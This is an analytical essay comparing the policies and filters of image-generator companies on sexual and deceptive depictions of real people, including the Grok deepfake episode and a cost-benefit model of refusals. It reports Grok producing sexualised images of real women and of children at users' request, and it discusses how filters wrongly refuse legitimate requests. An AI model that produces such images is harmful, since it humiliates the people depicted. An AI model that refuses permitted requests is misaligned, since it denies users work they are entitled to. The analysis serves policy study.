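OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, ban "non-consensual intimate content" and the use of a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A nude cartoon of a teacher seems to break the rule on intimate content but not the rule on likenesses, because nobody would take it for real. A realistic picture of her robbing a bank seems to break only the rule on likenesses.

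For uploaded pictures, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) went further. It told users not to edit images "that depict any real individual without their explicit consent". Taken literally, this forbids adding a party hat to a friend's photo without asking. Under the same guidance, the generator could depict many public figures from a written prompt, and those who objected could fill in a form. Whether consent was needed beforehand therefore depended on whether the picture began as a photo or a prompt, though there may be a simpler reason for the difference. The people a model can draw from a name are mostly famous, and artists have long drawn famous people without asking.

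Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans non-consensual intimate imagery and any sexually explicit content made for "pornography or sexual gratification", so it also covers pictures of people who don't exist. It bans impersonating someone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", which suggests that an honest label can make a realistic picture acceptable. Google may make exceptions for education, documentary, science and art, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. A Google help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" among the privacy violations that the company looks for.

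Grok's maker, formerly xAI, is now called SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026). Its rules, in effect since 14 August, forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in a sexual context (SpaceXSI, 2026). They also forbid pornographic likenesses, deceptive impersonation and portraying a person "in a false light". None of these rules mentions consent. They appear under a heading about violating people's privacy and publicity rights, so a woman who alters a picture of herself may not be breaking them, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

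| What triggers the rule | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uploaded photograph | Editing a real person's picture needs consent (2025 guidance) | No separate rule | Covered if the edit is sexual |
| A name | Public figures can opt out (2025 guidance) | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| A recognisable likeness | Yes, if it could confuse people | Yes, if used without consent | Yes, if pornographic, defamatory or misleading |
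| Photographic realism | Mentioned as one way to confuse people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sexual content | Banned without consent | Banned if explicit, whoever it shows | Banned for real people |
| Missing consent | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

All three companies ban sexual pictures of real people, and none limits the ban to pictures that look like photographs. Their written rules therefore protect the teacher shown in the nude cartoon better than American, European and British laws on intimate images do.

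Companies need technical means to enforce a written policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers make forbidden outputs less likely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they rate highly. Image generators also have separate filters, which raise most of the practical questions about origin and appearance.

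### What a company can tell at each stage

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three points at which the company can block a picture. A language model checks the wording of the request before the generator receives it. A second model then examines the prompt together with any uploaded picture, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding sentence can together produce a harmful edit. It also examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

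| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A name, and what the user wants | Whether the user is the person named |
| Uploaded photograph | A face, clothing and a rough age | Who took it, and whether the person knows about this use |
| Prompt and photograph together | What the edit would do to that person | Whether the person agreed |
| Finished picture | What it shows, and how realistic it is | Where the face came from |
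| Separate identity check | Whether the user's face matches the picture | What the person would agree to, and whether somebody is pressing them |

A company learns how a picture was made mostly from the prompt and any uploaded images. The final check can use only the picture's appearance, so if an edited photograph of a real person and a chance lookalike came out as identical files, a filter with no other information would have to treat them the same way. To screen for chance lookalikes, a company would have to compare every generated face with a database of everyone's faces. Such a database would be alarming for a company to keep, and the search would return far too many false matches.

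OpenAI tested its checks with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the more capable of its two new models, the request or picture was blocked for 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and the picture was harmless for 10.4%. For the remaining 0.52%, the user would have seen a forbidden picture. These percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts, which is a good result, but with so few prompts the true failure rate could be nearly 3%. In a mixed category that includes religious satire and compromising depictions of real people, the failure rate was 1.64%.

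OpenAI gives no figure for the opposite mistake, refusing people who have a good reason for asking. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether a low failure rate comes from accurate screening or from refusing almost everything.

### Ways of checking consent

A company can ask users whether the people in their uploads have consented. OpenAI told a US senator that the first version of Sora, its video generator, let only some users upload pictures of people, although artists valued the feature. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the second version launched with restrictions on uploads that showed a photorealistic person. OpenAI later announced in *Creating with Sora safely* that users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone in them had agreed. That lets a user include a grandmother in a birthday video, and a user who lies has at least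 broken a clear promise. But the company has to rely on the user's word, and someone who wants to humiliate a colleague won't hesitate to lie about consent.

Registration gives better evidence. With Sora's "cameo" feature, people could record their own face and voice and choose who was allowed to use them. The default matters more than the technology. If a generator refuses to depict anyone who hasn't registered, the woman in the flat is protected without doing anything. If it will depict anyone who hasn't objected, she has to find out which companies run generators and give each of them her face so that they can recognise it. Dead public figures need someone else to object for them. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting them but let their estates opt out of cameos.

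A registered person has also agreed to only certain uses of her image. Someone who lets her friends put her in silly videos hasn't agreed to pornography, and Benn doubts that a general permission could ever cover it. So a registration scheme still needs rules about content.

An adult who finds a picture of herself made with Google's Gemini app can complain to Google by uploading the picture, taking a selfie and passing a "liveness" check, which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. If Google upholds the complaint, it may block the account of the user who made the picture. Getting the picture taken down requires a different form.

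The selfie shows only that the woman looks like the person in the picture. It would presumably show the same for the chance lookalike, which was made by a man who had never heard of her. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer would need the maker's prompt and uploads, which Google may have but the woman does not.

Complaints also work only if somebody acts on them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* includes the criticism that controls inside one app do little for ordinary people, who can't search the whole web for misuse of their faces.

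### What failed at Grok

At the end of December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures by replying to a post with an instruction to Grok. To make and publish a sexual deepfake, people had previously needed a tool, a photograph of the victim and somewhere to post the result. On X the photographs were already there, and Grok posted the edited picture in the same thread, often under the woman's own picture.

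The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days to estimate that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by about 4,500 either way. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

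A more cautious review by The New York Times (2026) put sexualised images of women alone at 1.8 million or more, at least 41% of the posts. In 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year, the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. All these counts are based on what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from them how many of the people were real or had agreed.

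xAI already had a policy that banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok's pictures of children in minimal clothing apparently broke this policy. The wording left a gap for adults, because a picture of a colleague in a bikini may not be pornographic. X tried to close the gap by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 9 January and announcing on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing.

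The new rule sensibly combined an origin, a real person's photograph, with a type of content, and it covered more than nudity. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* shows how poorly it worked. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers sampled about two million public conversations with Grok, using ten accounts that checked its replies page at random times. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One of the researchers read them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images.

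In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those cases, the figure is 2.94%. The researchers couldn't verify who anyone was, so the people shown may have agreed in some of the other 1,469 cases, but this seems unlikely to have happened often.

The drop from 65% of images in January to 3% of conversations in the spring doesn't measure the effect of X's limits. The January figure covers any sexualised image, while the later one counts only explicit requests about real people, and the researchers had no data from before the limits. Not every confirmed case broke the rule of 14 January, but about 60% involved making someone's clothes more revealing, which X had promised to stop.

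So the failure was mainly one of enforcement. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, suggests why. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a news report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She thinks the company removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess.

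Many of the edits in the study, such as a different outfit or pose, look harmless one at a time and become abusive only when someone applies them to a particular woman's photograph. A filter for sexual words or bare skin will miss many of these edits. The researchers recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original picture.

X could also have paid more attention to its users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and 170 of those people accounted for 56% of the cases. If X had suspended each of the 170 after their first case, about 45% of the pictures in the sample would not have been made. This rule requires no theory about what makes a picture wrong, provided someone reliably spots each user's first case.

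IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem continued. The case brought by Ofcom, the British regulator, and described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), was still open in October, and the European Commission's case was unresolved in early December.

### Three rules for refusing

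A company could base its refusals on origin, on appearance, or on who is in the picture and what it shows. In their simplest forms, the rules are these:

- **Origin:** refuse to work from a real person's photograph or name unless that person has agreed.
- **Appearance:** refuse any picture of a person that would pass for a photograph.
- **Person and content:** refuse a sexual picture of a recognisable real person, in any style, unless that person has agreed.

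Two of the test images, the secret photograph and the hand-painted picture, aren't made with a generator. For these, suppose that a user uploads the finished image and asks the software to sharpen it. The table shows what each rule would require if the company knew all the relevant facts. In every case, the woman hasn't agreed.

| Test image | Origin | Appearance | Person and content |
|---|---|---|---|
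| Secret photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Edited photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Image made from a name alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chance lookalike | Allow | Refuse | Refuse, but the company can't know |
| Photorealistic painting by hand | Refuse, if the company knows about the photographs | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recognisable cartoon made from a photograph | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
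| Unrecognisable image made from someone's photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Image of no one | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The origin rule is the easiest to apply, because a company can see that someone has uploaded a face. It also fits Benn's and Kirkpatrick's view that people should have a say over what others make from their pictures. But it would stop a father from editing a team photograph so that his daughter's eyes are open, and a family from repairing a torn picture of a great-grandmother who can't consent. A satirist couldn't put a clown's nose on the president. Documentary makers who alter a witness's face to hide her identity would first have to prove that she had consented.

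An appearance rule works well against the harm to viewers. It protects the evidential value of real photographs, and a company can apply it by looking at the finished picture, without knowing whom it shows. It is also the only one of the three rules that would reliably stop the chance lookalike. But it forbids a great many legitimate uses, such as a furniture shop generating a family on a sofa or a director planning a scene with invented actors. It also allows the nude cartoon of the teacher. Limiting the rule to sexual pictures would allow the furniture shop's picture but still not help the teacher.

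The rule about person and content best fits the evidence about victims, because people harass women even over pictures that everyone knows are fake. It also does not restrict the father, the documentary maker or the furniture shop.

Its main difficulty is recognising real people. A model may recognise a film star's face, but it can't recognise the woman in the flat unless somebody uploads her photograph. In practice, the company will usually decide that a picture shows a real person because the user supplied a photograph or a name. How the picture was made is then evidence of who is in it, though not the reason for refusing. This is a good arrangement because a user is unlikely to get a good likeness of her without her photograph or a model that has learned her face, so the evidence is strongest for the most dangerous pictures.

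Companies also have to decide what counts as sexual. The researchers who studied Grok sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, and they suspect they missed forms of intimacy that matter in other cultures. For example, editing a picture to remove a woman's headscarf could ruin her reputation in some communities but not matter in others. A company with users in both would do better to include such edits in its rules once it knows about them than to rely on how much skin a picture shows.

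A ban on sexual images of real people also blocks some satire. Donald Trump was the third most frequent named target in the Grok study, and Elon Musk was also on the list. Some of those pictures were probably jokes about powerful men. But an exception for politicians would be a mistake, because it would also allow the kind of pictures of women in office that Giorgia Meloni sued over. It is better to read "sexual" narrowly for obvious cartoons of public figures. A drawing of a naked emperor with his belly hanging out is rude, but few people would call it pornography, and a company can allow it without allowing pictures like those of Meloni.

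The rule also burdens some artists and patients. A photographer may want to rework her own nude self-portraits, and a woman about to have breast surgery may want to see how she could look afterwards. The rule allows both if they can show that the picture is of them, but to do so they have to let a company scan their faces. In the Grok study, users claimed to be the person shown in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases. That supports refusing by default, although people who want help with their own intimate pictures are unlikely to ask in public.

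A refusal is also much less serious than a conviction. A satirist whose request is refused can still draw the image by hand, so a company may reasonably refuse in cases where a court should acquit. This argument is weaker when a few companies supply most of the tools, and when users are given no reason and cannot appeal.

### Counting the mistakes

Any filter will miss some abusive requests and refuse some legitimate ones, and a rule that looks strict may mostly block people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a generator receives 10,000 requests involving pictures of people in one day, 200 of them abusive, and its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. The filter stops 190 abusive requests and lets 10 through, but it also refuses 196 of the 9,800 legitimate requests, so slightly more than half of the requests it refuses are legitimate.

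These figures are plausible. The model that screened the Grok conversations flagged 2,643, and the human reader rejected 1,117 of them, or 2.3% of all the conversations that weren't confirmed as abusive.

The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 20 of the 10,000 requests were abusive, the same filter would stop 19 of them and refuse about 200 legitimate ones. So it makes little sense to treat a request to add a party hat with the same suspicion as a request to undress someone.

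Suppose 300 of the requests ask for a sexual edit of someone's photograph, and 180 of these are abusive. The company could refuse all 300 and use a much less strict filter on the other 9,700. This filter would catch only half of the 20 abusive requests in that group but wrongly refuse just 0.2% of the rest.

| Invented policy | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
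| One filter for everything | 190 | 196 |
| Refuse every sexual edit, with a gentle filter elsewhere | 190 | 139 |
| The same, but 80 people prove that the photograph is of them | 190 | 59 |

Treating sexual edits more strictly stops as much abuse and refuses fewer people. It works only if the company can identify the 300, which is harder when users ask for small changes one after another.

How sure should a company be before it refuses? Let p be the probability that a request is abusive, H the harm of making an abusive picture and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

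p > C / (C + H)

If an abusive sexual picture is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should refuse once the chance of abuse passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. The sexual edits in the example are far above that, at 60%. For a silly hat, where wrongly allowing the edit and wrongly refusing it are about equally bad, the company should refuse only if abuse is more likely than not. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and because people who are wrongly refused rarely make the news, a company that wants to look safe will be tempted to count the harm to them as zero.

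Sexual pictures of children are the clearest case for strictness. The harm (H) is so large that even a small suspicion justifies refusing, and almost nobody has a good reason to ask. A company should refuse to make these pictures in any style, whether or not the child is real, and should also refuse when someone presented as an adult might be under 18. Nobody is entitled to have a company make such a picture, though judges and philosophers may disagree about whether the state can punish someone for keeping one at home.

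Non-sexual pictures of real people need a different rule, because most of their harm comes from viewers who believe they are real. Companies have good reason to consider photographic realism in these cases, as OpenAI does in its rule on confusing likenesses. A newspaper should be able to generate a drawing of a politician in a courtroom that bars cameras. But a photorealistic version would look like a real photograph of the scene, and labeling it as AI-generated would help only while the label stayed attached.

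The White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong shows her crying after her arrest. It contains no nudity and nothing outlandish, so a filter that checks only the finished picture would find nothing wrong with it. To find out that the tears were fake, a company would have to compare the picture with the photograph the user uploaded.
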